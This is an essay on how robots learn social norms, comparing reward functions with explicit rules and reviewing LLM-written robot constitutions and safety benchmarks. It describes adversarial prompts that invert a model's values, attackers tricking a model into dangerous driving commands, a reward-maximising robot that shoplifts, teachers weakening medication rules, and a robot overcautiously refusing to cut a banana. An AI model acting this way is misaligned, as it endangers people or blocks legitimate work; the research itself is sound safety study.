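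A designer could keep a separate reward function for each nurse and compare them. Abel and colleagues list conflicts between teachers as an open problem and mention two solutions: make one person responsible for teaching the robot, or have the robot learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. Neither quite produces a norm, because a single teacher may pass on personal quirks, and everyone may enjoy having the robot bring coffee without demanding that anyone bring it.

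### Actions and their outcomes

Malle and colleagues mainly object that in the standard decision process, actions have value only for the situations they lead to. A robot can tell Ms. Jones about her medication politely or bluntly, and in both cases she ends up informed. If politeness makes her happier, that is a different outcome, but to account for it the robot would need to represent her state of mind and have rewards tuned to it. With a norm, it can be polite without predicting how she will feel, or even knowing what will happen next.

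This criticism applies to some reward functions more than others. Hsiung and colleagues' robot receives a reward for the colour of the square it enters, so the reward doesn't distinguish between ways of entering. A reward of the general form R(s,a) depends on the action as well as the state, so a designer can reward knocking itself, whatever happens afterwards.

Intentions are harder to include. Arnold and colleagues argue that people judge an action by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms it follows, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot might behave the same way today whether it stays out of the isolation room because entry is forbidden or because its battery is low and the corridor has a charger. A nurse who asks why it took the corridor would want to know which reason applied, and couldn't tell from a total reward of 7.29.

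### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues also prove that some norms can't be expressed as a reward function unless the robot's description of the situation includes part of its history. Their example uses three abstract states, but a laundry task would illustrate the point equally well.

A robot carries dirty linen from the ward to the laundry and clean linen back, always through the same corridor. In the corridor it should turn towards the laundry if it has come from the ward, and towards the ward if it has come from the laundry. Suppose the robot's state includes only its current location. Then for any reward function over these three places, there is a best policy that always turns the same way in the corridor, so no such function can make alternating the only best policy.

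Arnold and colleagues say that such a policy breaks the norms half the time. That is true of a robot that turns at random, but a robot that always turns the same way does worse. If it always turns towards the laundry, it gets the first trip right and then never brings anything back.

The obvious solution is to include whether the robot is carrying dirty linen in its description of its situation. Arnold and colleagues accept that this works for any particular norm. But to cover every possible norm, the description would have to include the robot's whole history. The robot would then never be in the same situation twice, so it couldn't apply what it learned in one situation to another. It could instead record only the morally relevant history, but inverse reinforcement learning doesn't determine what that is. The proof is therefore less damaging to rewards than it first appears, because it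 shows only that someone has to specify what the robot should remember. A written norm is a convenient way to do that.

### The case for rewards

Abel and colleagues begin their argument with the weaknesses of the rule-based systems they review. Designers of these systems have to write the ethical rules or duties in advance, and a robot can't reason about a case its rules don't cover or act sensibly while it is unsure what is right.

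Their alternative treats the correct ethical reward function as a hidden fact about the world. The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the usual model in which the robot can't see the whole state and has to form beliefs about it from observations. Feedback, demonstrations and language count as observations. The robot can then calculate whether finding out more is worthwhile before it acts.

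In a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death, a robot assigns equal probability to two possibilities. Either baking a cake is ethical, with a value of 1, or killing three people is, with a value of 3. Baking immediately is worth 0.5 on average, and killing immediately is worth 1.5. Asking first and then doing whichever act is ethical is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the robot asks. It can't make its task easier by avoiding the answer, because its objective is the true value, whatever it currently believes.

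In their other example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the long way round gives a reward of 5.7, while the short way gives 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot does. Asking the person reduces the reward by 0.5.

Abel and colleagues conclude that when there is a fire, the robot should ask, but whether asking is best depends on the robot's beliefs. Without discounting, asking is worth 6.0 if the object matters more and 5.2 if the robot does. At even odds that averages 5.6, slightly less than taking the long way. Asking is the best choice only if the robot already considers it between about 63% and 97% likely that the object matters more. The framework handles these cases correctly, but someone has to choose the numbers,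 and a small change in them can affect whether the robot asks.

### Penalties and constraints

A robot that maximises reward will break a rule whenever the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a shop selling a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the robot, where being caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket yields 30. Stealing it yields 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught, so the robot steals if p is below 0.3. A second robot that inferred rewards from the first robot's behaviour would also learn to shoplift.

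The example is slightly unfair because the rewards penalise getting caught rather than stealing. A penalty for the theft itself would help, but a valuable enough trinket would still outweigh it. The nurse robot has the same problem even though its penalty is for entering the isolation room. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 3, it takes the corridor for a delivery worth 10. The advantage of the shorter route through the room grows with the value of the delivery, and it exceeds the penalty once the delivery is worth more than about 17.5.

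The alternative is a hard constraint. Arnold and colleagues propose that the robot first find the options that best satisfy the norms, then maximise reward among those. In their example, a robot on a 3×3 grid can reach either of two goals. A norm forbids the easier goal to reach, so the robot learns to go to the other, even if the forbidden goal has a higher reward.

| Delivery | With a penalty of 3 | With a hard constraint |
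|---|---|---|
| Routine, worth 10; corridor open | Corridor (7.29 against 6.00) | Corridor |
| Urgent, worth 20; corridor open | Isolation room (15.00 against 14.58) | Corridor |
| Life-saving, worth 1,000; corridor closed | Isolation room (897 against 0 for staying put) | Stays at the desk |

The constraint gives the better result in the second row but, most people would think, a terrible one in the third. It also prevents accidental violations by a robot that uses the softmax policy, because the robot can no longer choose the isolation room.

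A large enough penalty can imitate a constraint if the designer knows the highest reward any errand could have. But when the robot's movements are uncertain, either one can stop it from doing its errands. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that it will slip into the isolation room on its first move towards the corridor. With a penalty of 10,000, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the delivery is worth, so the robot stays at the desk. A constraint can have the same effect. The planning methods that Arnold and colleagues recommend maximise the probability of satisfying the norms before they consider reward, and staying at the desk is certain to satisfy this norm. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* also separates norms from reward. Its robot optimises its task while following an ethical framework, such as a set of duties that stronger duties can override.

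Malle and colleagues want the robot to make trade-offs because people do. Most people, for example, accept a lie that saves a life. Their robot would choose the plan that reaches its goal with the lowest penalty for broken norms, where each norm's penalty depends on its deontic force. This brings back the problem of finite penalties. If the penalties simply add up, parking in the corridor three times, at 0.4 each, counts as worse than entering the isolation room once, at 1.

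They therefore suggest a threshold of force at which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading off norms. Their example is a force below 0.5, which would include every prohibition on a scale from −1 to +1. In the third row of the table, the robot would rightly call a nurse. Consulting a supervisor is a good solution as long as one is available to answer.

### Why obeying earns nothing

Malle and colleagues penalize their robot for breaking norms but give it no reward for following them, because at any moment it is obeying countless prohibitions, such as those against crashing into particular objects.

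Suppose the robot had 1,000 prohibitions and earned 0.01 points at each step for each one it obeyed, or 10 points per step if it obeyed them all. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing at the desk forever would be worth 100 points. If the errand ends at Ms. Jones's door, delivering the medication by the corridor would be worth only about 42, including the 10 points for the delivery. The total would also depend on how the designer divided up the rules, since splitting "don't crash" into 50 prohibitions would give the robot 50 small rewards instead of one.

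Penalties avoid this, because a robot that breaks no norms receives no penalty, however many norms there are. They also work better for prescriptions. A robot rewarded for knocking could spend the day knocking on doors, while one penalized for entering without knocking has no reason to look for doors. But if all the norms are prohibitions, the robot could avoid every penalty by standing still.

The algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues does not follow this principle. In the worked example, the instruction "Take the corridor" gave corridor squares a positive weight, which rewards the robot for complying. A designer could cap the weights for norms at zero, and the robot would then have to account for the instruction with a penalty elsewhere, most likely on the isolation room.

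### Storing norms as rules

Arnold and colleagues propose keeping the norms separate and explicit, and using reinforcement learning to find good behaviour within them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* also contrasts rewards that reflect norms implicitly with norms that the robot represents explicitly. It points out that explicit norms also allow planning and logical reasoning, which can be an advantage.

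| Format | What the teacher supplies | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Instructions and scores | Numbers for features, or for situations and actions |
| Rules with evidence | Sentences such as "You should not park here" | A behaviour, a context and the evidence for each verdict |
| Predicate rules | Permissions for single objects, or a whole rule | The conditions that make an action off limits |
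| Temporal logic | A sentence, or whole attempts marked acceptable or unacceptable | A formula about the order of events |
| Behaviour tree | Conditions and steps in order | A branching plan |

#### Rules that keep track of the evidence

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that stores what people approve of separately from what they usually do. For each behaviour and context, it can record whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and how often it occurs, from "never" to "continuously". It can therefore record that people often cheat without inferring that cheating is acceptable.

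The program combines conflicting remarks using Dempster–Shafer theory, a form of probability in which some of the weight can stay undecided. For each remark, it gives a weight of 0.9 to the verdict expressed and leaves 0.1 undecided. It then multiplies the weights from different remarks, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose two nurses say "You should not park in the corridor" and a third says "You can park there." The weight for "impermissible" is (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1 = 0.099, the weight for "optional" is 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, and 0.001 stays undecided. After rescaling, the weights are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. The program accepts a verdict when the middle of its range reaches 0.9, so it accepts "impermissible". If a fourth nurse also permits parking there, the two verdicts have about 0.50 each and the program accepts neither.

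The program keeps the disagreement among these remarks visible, whereas a reward function would have averaged them into one mildly negative number. However, the program gives every remark the same weight, so one nurse who says something twice counts as much as two nurses who each say it once. It also maps both "should" and "must" to "obligatory", which loses the differences in deontic force that Malle and colleagues consider essential.

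Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that express a norm or a frequency and 135 that do not. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It also correctly answered all 47 questions about approval and all 47 about frequency. The questions covered the same behaviours and contexts as the sentences, so this tests understanding and memory more than generalisation. The program didn't have to act on what it had learned. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) put similar norms on a Pepper robot, which asks a person about each new context and updates its uncertainty, but the paper also left acting on the norms to future work.

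#### Whose cup is it?

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns rules about ownership and acts on them. A typical rule forbids throwing an object away if it belongs to anyone. The robot may do anything that no rule or specific permission forbids.

A nurse could teach such a rule through individual cases. Suppose the nurse stops the robot from clearing away Ms. Jones's cup. "Never clear anything away" would fit this case. If the nurse then lets the robot clear away a paper cup that belongs to nobody, the program looks for extra conditions that separate the two cases and may arrive at "don't clear away things that belong to someone". The nurse can also state the rule directly. If the stated rule conflicts with earlier permissions, the program narrows it, since people often leave out exceptions.

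A robot that knows a rule against throwing away people's belongings can also use a prohibition to infer that an object has an owner. Suppose it considers it 30% likely that a blanket belongs to someone. If a nurse forbids it to throw the blanket away and no other rule could explain why, it concludes that the blanket has an owner. If the blanket is red and the robot also knows a rule against throwing away anything red, the probability stays at 30%. A reward function that had only learned a penalty for throwing away this blanket would give the robot no reason to draw either conclusion.

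Tan and colleagues tested the program in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three possible owners. The program had to learn three rules from permissions for individual blocks. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58% of the time.

| Blocks with permissions | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
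| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block the rules allowed, and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned. When the task was to collect the blocks instead, the difference was smaller, with 6.3 mistakes for the robot that learned and 8.75 for the one that didn't.

The researchers also demonstrated the system on a Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one user stopped it with "No Baxter, that's mine!", it left that user's other objects alone and refused a second user's request to throw the first object away. When the second user then claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot accepted this claim and threw the object away. A hospital would need stricter limits on whose claims a robot accepts.

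These rules also allow for uncertainty. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, it leaves the wallet alone only if the designer has set the threshold for obedience below 0.75. The program handles only prohibitions on the robot's own actions, and it can't yet express borrowing or resolve conflicts between norms. Still, it weakens Abel and colleagues' objection that designers must write every rule in advance, because designers only have to supply the vocabulary, such as ownership, colour and location.

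#### Rules about order

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, so "Do not enter until you have knocked" can be written as a formula. A program can convert that formula into an automaton, a small diagram of steps. Here the automaton records whether the robot has knocked, which is the kind of memory the laundry robot lacked.

Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work that translates spoken instructions into such formulas. They also suggest inferring the automaton from behaviour, using acceptable and unacceptable sequences of events, but report no test of this. Well-behaved nurses would supply only acceptable sequences, and an automaton that allows everything would fit those too. Evaluative feedback could supply the unacceptable ones if the robot proposed whole plans and a nurse marked each as acceptable or not. The marked plans could also be used to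 check formulas translated from instructions.

Behaviour trees build the order of checks and actions into the robot's plan. The robot repeatedly works down from the top of the tree. One branch might check for a red sign and send the robot another way, while the next makes it knock, wait and enter. A nurse who asks why the robot stopped can see which condition failed. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* examines which cognitive and social properties of human norms a robot's architecture can include. It argues that behaviour trees are promising and discusses unsolved challenges.

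### Reading a rule and extending it

Explicit rules have a practical advantage because people can inspect and correct them. When Tan and colleagues' program had few permissions or was unsure about ownership, its rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones, even though they predicted most permissions correctly. A person who reads such a rule can replace it with the right one. But a nurse would have trouble recognising the instruction "Take the corridor" in the three weights the robot learned from it. Rules are also easier to update when the community changes its mind, because someone can delete one without retraining the rest.

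However, a rule applies only to the cases its terms cover. Olson and Forbus's program combines evidence only when the behaviour and context are the same, so it does not count advice about eating on buses as evidence about eating on trams. A neural reward function might treat buses and trams as similar and get the answer right without being taught about trams. It might also treat a sleeping patient as similar to an unoccupied bed, and nobody would discover that error by reading the function.

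*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) combines the two approaches. People write the norms down, a program turns them into rewards, and the robot learns from those rewards with whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the designer prefers. The same norms can then guide learning in different domains, and a nurse can read them. But the rewards they generate are still finite, so a valuable enough goal could outweigh them unless the designer adds a constraint.

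The results for these formats can't be ranked, because the researchers measured different things on different tasks. In a fair comparison, the same nurses would teach the same norms to robots that store them as rewards, rules or trees. Researchers would then count violations in rooms the robots had never seen, and ask the nurses to find and correct a mistake deliberately added to each robot's norms.

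## Starting rules refined by teaching

A hospital can't write down a norm for every situation, and teaching a robot from nothing could take thousands of replies, so Malle and colleagues propose combining the two methods. Researchers first find out which norms a community has and store them as a starting norm base, the norms the robot has before anyone teaches it. Members of the community then correct the plans the robot proposes, at first in text and later in virtual reality. The physical robot starts work only once it obeys the norms reliably and its users trust it.

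Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the whole design in 2020, but they had run two experiments on how to collect the norms.

### What people list and what they recognise

In the first experiment, 80 people recruited online each saw pictures of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each person was asked either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here", and had 60 seconds per picture to type answers. Two assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read books".

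People listed an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms, depending on the scene and the question. They listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions on average, and agreed less about the prohibitions. On average, 77% of the people asked named a scene's most popular prescription, but agreement fell quickly for less popular ones. These percentages are rough because at most about 20 people answered each question for each scene, assuming the groups were equal in size.

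Malle and colleagues then took the ten most popular norms of each kind for every scene and counted how many also appeared in the lists for other scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one scene | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |
| Average number of other scenes in which a norm reappeared | 0.125 | 1.05 |

The 80 prescriptions include 75 different ones, but the 80 prohibitions include only a little over 50. A designer may therefore find it worth checking whether a prohibition that people name in one scene also applies in the others, while prescriptions have to be collected separately for each scene.

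In the second experiment, 100 people saw a scene and a series of actions, and pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed there (or, in the other condition, prohibited). Seven of the 14 actions came from the first group's list for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. People recognised a scene's own prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously. They recognised prohibitions more slowly and less reliably, and distinguished less clearly between the scene's own prohibitions and those from other scenes.

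The design probably exaggerates this last difference, because many prohibitions hold in several places and one borrowed from another place may still be correct. If people named "no smoking" for the restaurant but forgot it for the library, the experiment would count it as not belonging to the library, although anyone who pressed "yes" would be right.

A designer who only asks nurses to list their norms will collect too few, because people who have a minute to make a list leave out norms they would recognise at once. Only asking nurses to approve a list may produce too many, since people accepted about half of the prescriptions that Malle and colleagues offered them from other scenes.

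### The prohibition nobody mentions

Leaving out a prohibition is usually worse than leaving out a prescription, because the robot treats any action without a norm as irrelevant in that context. If the nurses forget to tell it to announce itself, the robot is rude, but if they forget to forbid it from entering the isolation room, it has no norm against going in, and its mild norm of being efficient favours the short cut.

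Asking more people helps up to a point. If each nurse has a 15% chance of listing a certain prohibition, five nurses will all miss it 44% of the time, and 20 nurses only 4% of the time. But if the chance is 2% per nurse, all 20 will still miss it 67% of the time. These figures are correct only if nurses forget independently, and people who trained on the same ward probably forget the same things.

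The prohibitions least likely to come up are those that no person would think of breaking. For example, nobody needs to tell a new nurse not to rest the medicine tray on a sleeping patient. Malle and colleagues suggest adding norms from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. These sources should supply many of the official prohibitions, but probably not this one.

Typing a list is also harder than teaching in one respect, because people have to recall each rule unprompted. A nurse who sees the robot heading for the isolation room only has to object. This is the main reason to collect corrections after the initial list of norms.

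### The norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues call the correction stage a norm-learning game. The teacher puts the robot in a context and gives it a task, such as taking Ms. Jones her medication from the front desk. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher comments on it before the robot carries anything out. The game should catch three kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Correction | What the robot changes |
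|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | It takes the isolation room for an ordinary patient's room | "This is an isolation room. You can tell by the red sign." | It links the new label to the features of the room |
| Missing norm | It collects pain medication without asking anyone | "You need the chief physician's permission for that." | It adds the norm to the set for this context |
| Wrong force | It goes through an open door before announcing itself | "Announcing yourself is more important." | It adjusts the force of the norms and keeps both |

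In the first version of the game, the teacher has to choose the kind of correction, which keeps the robot from confusing a mistake about the room with a missing norm. Suppose the robot mistakes the isolation room for an ordinary patient's room, and the nurse says only "Don't go in there." If the robot takes this to mean that a norm is missing, it will add a ban on entering patients' rooms and never deliver Ms. Jones's medication.

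Corrections to a norm's force are the most ambiguous. Suppose the robot gives entering by an open door a force of +0.5 and announcing itself +0.4. If the teacher says that announcing is "more important", the robot should rank it above entering, but a force of either 0.51 or 1 would achieve that. A graded word such as "required" narrows the range. Often the teacher also means that the robot should announce itself before entering, which it can store only if its format can express order.

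The game can correct only mistakes that appear in the robot's proposals. If the robot never proposes to rest the tray on a patient, no teacher will forbid that. The robot could propose odd plans on purpose, and virtual reality would be a safe place to try them. But with 50 actions there are over six million possible four-step plans, so teachers need to see the few that are both plausible and wrong.

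### Rules written by a language model

Language models can help find such cases. Many recent robots run on models that process language and images, and designers can state norms in ordinary sentences at the start of the prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. For this work, researchers at Google DeepMind had a model describe possible accidents and write rules based on them.

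The process starts with an ordinary picture from a robot's or a person's camera. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the picture to include it. The model then writes harmful instructions for the new scene and rules to prevent them, for example that the robot must never point a running chainsaw at a living being. A merging program keeps a rule only if it isn't already covered by the list and creates no ethical conflict.

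The model can also amend a rule by repeatedly generating a case in which the rule gives a bad result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For example, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. A surgical robot that followed this law literally would refuse to operate, so the model adds that the robot should minimise harm.

This resembles the norm-learning game, except that a model generates both the mistake and the correction. The method starts from things that go wrong, so it produces many prohibitions, which addresses the weakness of human lists. But the rules reflect what a model labels as dangerous, and nobody on the ward has asked for them. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution for the place where it will apply. For example, a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while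 a hospital needs robots that work among people.

To test a constitution, the researchers gave the model a situation and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. They compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran an adversarial version, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. This shows how well the rules guide the model's answers when its own values don't help.

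| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

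The best average was 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without a constitution, but the gain in normal use was only four percentage points. Most of the remaining gain comes from the adversarial version, where the comparison is uneven because a model without a constitution had to judge whether the instruction was desirable, and the prompt had reversed that judgement. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so chance probably raised the best score slightly. Amending greatly improved the generated rules but made Asimov's worse.

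The highest-scoring constitution runs to roughly 50,000 words, and no ward manager will review that much text. Another set of 32 rules is only 12,545 characters long, takes about ten minutes to read, and averaged 82.3%, two points lower. That seems an acceptable loss for a hospital that wants its staff to check the rules.

The adversarial scores also suggest that rules should name specific actions. A short constitution that appealed to what a good person would do scored 88.8% in normal use but 61.3% in the adversarial version, because it relied on the model's idea of goodness. Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with a rule like "Do not exit the fenced area", which does not depend on that idea. A ward should therefore write "Do not enter rooms with a red sign" and not just "Keep patients safe".

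Concrete rules can still be misapplied. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution objected to cutting a banana because it had a rule protecting fragile items. A person would quickly correct this mistake, which is a good reason to let people keep teaching a robot that already has written rules.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Judging an instruction is easier for a model than acting well. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested whether models can apply written limits to pictures. In a typical case, the robot couldn't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely pick up. Across 164 combinations of picture and limit, the models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

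GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the leading models of September 2025, identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. A robot with this weakness could state the rule about isolation rooms correctly and still drive past the red sign. Jindal and colleagues trained models on worked examples of reasoning about such limits, and these models outperformed all the leading ones.

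Social norms were even harder for 2025 models. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,853 questions about short first-person videos, many of which put two norms in conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping them conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The model had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%.

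Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 of these tasks and sorted the mistakes. In over 70%, the models reasoned badly about norms, and in fewer than 25% they misperceived what was happening. Judging a grip from a picture takes finer perception than noticing that someone is stuck, which may explain why Jindal and colleagues' models had trouble with video. As models improved, a growing share of their mistakes came from prioritizing the wrong norm. If that continues, corrections of force will become the most valuable part of the norm-learning game.

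The same researchers found some support for storing norms by context. When they showed GPT-4o the answers people had agreed on for five similar scenes, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Answers for five random scenes raised it only to 41.3%. A starting norm base sorted by context is one way to give a robot examples from similar scenes.

More recent tests come closer to measuring what robots do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an overview of these tests, describes one set of 750 household tasks in which robot-controlling programs refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In another set, programs that recognised hazards well still hardly ever refused. Most of these tests use simulated homes, so a hospital can learn little from them about how a robot would behave in its corridors.

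In July 2026, Parada announced a test of whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). She describes the new model as Google DeepMind's safest yet at following safety constraints. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. *ARC* (2026) points out that testing a model doesn't determine what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site, so even if the model scored perfectly, someone at the site would still have to decide that.

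### When teachers disagree

Malle and colleagues recruit the teachers from the community where the robot will work, and want the robot to compare everyone's feedback, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification.

When people give a robot conflicting instructions, asking them why they disagree is often better than averaging what they say. Suppose the day staff tell the robot to announce itself clearly and the night staff tell it to be silent. If it averaged the two, it would announce itself quietly at all hours, which follows neither instruction. If it asks, it can learn that the time of day matters and store day and night as separate contexts, instead of treating the conflict as a disagreement about how strongly a single norm applies.

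Other disagreements are real, and sometimes one teacher wants something for convenience. For example, four nurses might rate parking in the corridor at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, while a fifth, who likes having the robot close by, rates it at +1. The mean is −0.48, but the median is −0.8, so the fifth nurse's rating has little effect if the robot uses the median. Pooling doesn't help when most of the teachers want the wrong thing.

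### Seven troubles

Coggins and Steinert (2023) start from that possibility in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*. They object to the assumption that a robot behaves well if it follows a community's norms. People follow many norms out of habit or fear of disapproval, and some norms are unjust.

The people who choose a robot's norms may overlook people who follow different ones. Coggins and Steinert call this norm bias, and imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, as many workplaces expect, and so offends some Muslim women. Those who choose the norms may also be paternalistic, deciding for other people what is good for them. A robot that ignores any command containing a swear word forces its users to stop swearing at it, although their swearing harms nobody. Letting everyone vote replaces paternalism with the tyranny of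 the majority. If 51% want a norm and 49% don't, almost half the users will think the robot behaves badly.

Recruiting patients and visitors as teachers along with the nurses is part of the answer, and it fits the inclusive design that Coggins and Steinert recommend. Patients could still be outvoted, but many norms don't need a vote. Whether the robot calls a patient "Ms. Jones" or uses her first name affects mainly her, so she can decide, and the next patient can decide differently. The starting norm base would then supply only the default. Individual choice doesn't work for noise in the corridor, which everyone has to share.

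People may also misreport what they want. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they believed that everyone else approved. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. It complicates the definition of a norm that Malle and colleagues use, because such drinking can meet both of the definition's conditions, that enough people do it and that enough people seem to demand it. A robot could learn this norm perfectly and help to sustain it.

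Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to find out whether people truly endorse a norm. A private questionnaire would probably work better, since people may also hide their opinions in a focus group. Each nurse could report whether they support the norm and what percentage of their colleagues they think support it. If 20% support it but the average guess is 80%, the hospital has reason to discuss the norm before anyone teaches it to a robot.

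People who openly reject a norm can still find it easier to follow, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. Staff who believe in equal treatment might still recommend a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female one for a robot that helps. A robot that learned from their behaviour would pick up the habit they want to lose. Written rules have an advantage because people can write down the standard they would like to meet. But Coggins and Steinert warn that some users will resent a robot that departs from what they are used to.

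Norms also go out of date. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have been at least a nuisance. Continued teaching is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to know how quickly the robot should adapt. Suppose that shaking hands has a force of +0.8, everyone now rates it at −0.8, and each rating moves the robot's value a tenth of the way towards the new one. The value becomes negative after seven ratings. If each rating moves it only a hundredth of the way, this takes 69. The faster robot adapts sooner when a norm really changes, but seven ratings from pranksters would also be enough to give an ordinary courtesy a negative value. Coggins and Steinert similarly point out that when people break a norm, nobody can tell at first whether they are being rude or starting a trend.

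The last problem is that robots themselves change norms. People who get used to giving voice assistants curt commands may start to sound rude to each other. A robot that behaves like a nurse may lead patients to expect things it can't do, such as increasing their painkillers, and may make care by machines seem normal. Repeated rounds of the norm-learning game would show that norms had changed since the robot arrived, but not whether the change was for the better. Coggins and Steinert accept that technical measures can't solve all of these problems, but they don't want researchers to give up on norm-following robots.

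### Limits that no user can teach away

The norm-learning game lets teachers weaken a norm as well as strengthen it. A patient in pain could use this to teach the robot that it doesn't need the physician's permission to give out tablets. Pooling input from many teachers would dilute one patient's influence, but not the influence of a whole ward of patients who want their tablets sooner. Some norms should therefore be fixed so that teachers can't change them.

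Sermanet and colleagues propose protecting such norms with a separate, guarded module that users can't talk to. It would check every command against the constitution before the command reaches the robot's body. They didn't build the full system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands of the kind that attackers had tricked a model into giving. With some constitutions, a second model caught all seven. It also caught all seven without a constitution when the researchers told it to reason step by step and to ignore any claim that the scene wasn't real, which suggests that having a second model check commands may matter as much as the rules it is given.

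No such module can detect every lie. Someone could hand the robot a box of sleeping pills and say that it contains vitamins for Ms. Jones, and a rule against unauthorised medication would help only if the robot could check the contents. Limits on movement also depend on the robot's sensors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but adds that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting to triggering low-level safety systems when needed, for example to avoid a collision.

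Fixed limits also bring back the charge of paternalism, since someone has to impose them on everyone else. Coggins and Steinert appeal to the liberal principle that people may live as they like if they don't harm others, and that principle suggests how far fixed limits should go. It supports a fixed rule about isolation rooms, because an infection spreads to people who never agreed to the risk, but not one about swearing. The hospital can keep a fixed rule from going out of date by tying it to a condition instead of a place. If the robot must stay out of any room with a red sign, a nurse updates where the rule applies by taking the sign down when the patient recovers.
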